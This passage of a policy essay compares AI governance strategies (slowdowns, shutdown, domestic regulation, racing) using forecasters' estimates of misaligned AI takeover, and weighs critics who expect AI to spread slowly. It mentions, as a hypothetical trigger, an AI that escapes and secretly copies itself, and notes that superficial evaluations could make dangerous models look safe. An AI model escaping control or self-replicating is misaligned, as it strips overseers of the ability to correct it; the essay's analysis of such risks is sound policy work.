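| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

There are no figures for Plan S. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The range for the chance that Plan A happens is slightly lower than the one Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours.

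The co-authors' estimates differ most for plans with less delay. Under Plan C, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a 7% risk of takeover with ten years of strong international cooperation. According to Hamamoto, the co-authors' estimates for the newer Plan A imply a risk of 19–30%. The two plans differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much such estimates depend on the forecaster and the details of the plan.

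Lifland's estimates also suggest that delay alone is not enough. Under Plan A, the chance of a misaligned takeover is 28%, and the chance of avoiding one but still falling short of a great future is 30%. If humanity avoids a takeover, it has a 58% chance of a great future under Plan A and a 40% chance under Plan D. Plan A's advantage therefore comes mostly from avoiding a takeover, and a good settlement remains far from certain even after a long delay. "Great" is a demanding standard, though, so the outcomes in that 30% need not all be terrible.

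The plan that would be safest if achieved isn't always the best one to attempt. Suppose a campaign for Plan A has a 10% chance of success. If failure leads to Plan D, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 30%, which is worse than the 45% from C+. If failure leads to C+, the chance is about 48%. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore much safer if domestic regulation is ready as a fallback.

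The AI Futures Project moved in this direction in August 2026, when it said that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into an international agreement, the reverse of Plan A's order. One of its proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would require them to reserve perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety work that outsiders could inspect.

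### Shutdown or slowdown?

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse eventually, perhaps within about a decade. Lifland argues that Plan A would leave a better chance if a deal broke down after three years, because scientists would have finished more alignment research with better AI to help them and to study. Under Plan S, they would have gained time but learned less.

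Critics have three main replies. Stopping all new training is simpler than deciding, model by model, what is safe, so officials are less likely to make a fatal mistake. A ban on new models may also be easier to defend politically than a limit that keeps rising. And AI at the level of top experts might be dangerous without being good at the hardest parts of alignment research. Lifland accepts the first point and says that if deals rarely broke down, the two plans would be close in value, with Plan S possibly ahead.

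Nate Soares of MIRI suggests that an attempt at Plan A could come before a shutdown, as thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He doubts that the plan would work as written because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch. They would have to stop just when AI was making their countries rich and their advisers were reporting progress. A treaty could make the switch more likely by specifying in advance which test results would trigger a shutdown.

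### If AI spreads slowly

These comparisons all assume that AI could change the world very quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have a large effect, as electricity did, but over decades. Even if AI models improve quickly, companies and hospitals still have to test them, redesign jobs and change their rules.

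Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to commit terrorism, wage cyberwar, undermine democracy or exploit others than about AI escaping control. They favour resilience, which means limiting such harms and recovering from them. This often requires spreading AI widely so that no company or government controls it. On their view, a strong delay strategy would keep useful tools from people for little benefit, and a treaty that restricted AI to a few licensed developers would create the concentration of power they fear.

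They also doubt that governments can find a simple compromise between the two strategies. Keeping AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would make markets less competitive. Encouraging open models would make society more resilient against ordinary harms but could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* likewise says that open models promote innovation and prevent concentration but need strong defences against misuse.

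Some supporters of a slowdown agree that the premise is decisive. thezvi writes that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who does doubt this, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people who don't.

The argument that AI will spread slowly is strong for most of the economy. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic doesn't refute it, because a company can change its own research much faster than a country can reorganise its hospitals. But a dangerous system might not need to spread through the economy first. If AI mainly accelerated AI research, it could become extremely capable inside a few data centres while most office workers were still learning to use older models. Resilience also helps only with disasters that people can recover from.

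As a compromise, one sceptical reader of the Plan A debate would support some international agreement if AI pushed yearly economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%, or if it caused a security threat far worse than any so far, such as an AI that escaped and secretly copied itself to other computers. Such triggers let people who disagree about the future agree on a rule today. But in the AI Futures Project's account of Plan D, only about a year passes between the automation of coding and superintelligence, so growth and unemployment might not reach those levels until it is too late. A better trigger would also use measurements from inside AI companies, such as how much of their research AI performs.

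### Do the strategies compete for political will?

The two strategies compete when a campaign has to choose one demand. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, an online discussion, one participant argues that recent political momentum points more towards Plan S than Plan A and asks why campaigners don't use that momentum. The participant also finds it abhorrent to hand power to AI within little more than a decade. The reply is that a ban on all progress can't last for millennia, and that the world would face the same choices again after the ban broke down.

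Putting delay first makes the initial coalition larger, because it can include both people who want time to align a superintelligence and people who never want anyone to build one. A campaign can keep both groups together by leaving the end state vague, but this postpones their hardest argument, and the coalition may split once negotiations over a settlement begin.

The message of delay also spreads more easily. thezvi lists the five ideas from Plan A that he expects people to discuss most. Slowing AI comes first, followed by a deal with China, monitoring compute, MACD, and the point that AI would still develop very fast. The list leaves out dividing power among more companies and countries, which is one of the plan's main aims. Supporters of a lasting balance may need to attach their demands to an early slowdown bill or risk having them forgotten.

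Pursuing one strategy helps the other when both depend on convincing leaders that AI is dangerous. A president who takes loss of control seriously has a reason to slow down and to offer rivals fair terms. But a campaign could lose that president's trust by demanding a halt too early or predicting a disaster that doesn't come.

### Steps that serve both

Some measures would help whichever strategy comes first, and several would help even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

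| Step | Use in a slowdown | Use in a lasting balance | Use if AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips | Finding banned training runs | Showing each country how strong its rivals are | Keeping terrorists away from large amounts of compute |
| Independent evaluation of models | Deciding when to stop and when to resume | Finding hidden loyalties and sudden leads | Finding ordinary faults and chances for misuse |
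| Crisis channels between governments | Sorting out suspected violations | Preventing a false alarm from causing an attack | Responding together to cyberattacks and accidents |
| Openness about research and incidents | Spotting dangerous work | Letting outsiders check companies and officials | Giving regulators evidence of real harm |

Barnett and Scher make a similar case for their Off Switch, which would also help against terrorism and instability between states. Narayanan and Kapoor call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. Scher and colleagues outline a staged route to their treaty, so a government could begin with early measures before deciding on a halt.

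According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's list of near-term measures includes transparency, chip tracking, research on verification and more AI experts in government. It also includes enforcing existing export controls, which serve the two strategies less equally than the other measures do. The controls slow China and preserve the American lead, which might make China more willing to accept a deal but could also convince it that the United States wants to contain it.

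Even the shared steps have risks. A government could use a chip register to harass researchers or protect favoured companies, and a rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Independent courts should be able to review how officials use the data. Evaluators also need enough access to find serious problems, because a superficial test could make a dangerous model look safe.

In the sequencing example with the worse collapse, delaying first gave a 0.37 chance of a good settlement, and pursuing one directly gave 0.40. Suppose monitoring and crisis channels raised the slowdown's chance of holding to 0.5, the chance of a good settlement after a collapse to 0.2, and the chance from pursuing one directly to 0.45. Both orders would then give 0.45, so a government could gain from monitoring and crisis channels even if it never worked out which strategy should come first.

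There may not be much time to act. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. If the monitoring equipment for data centres takes one or two years to develop, work that starts in early 2027 will finish between early 2028 and early 2029.
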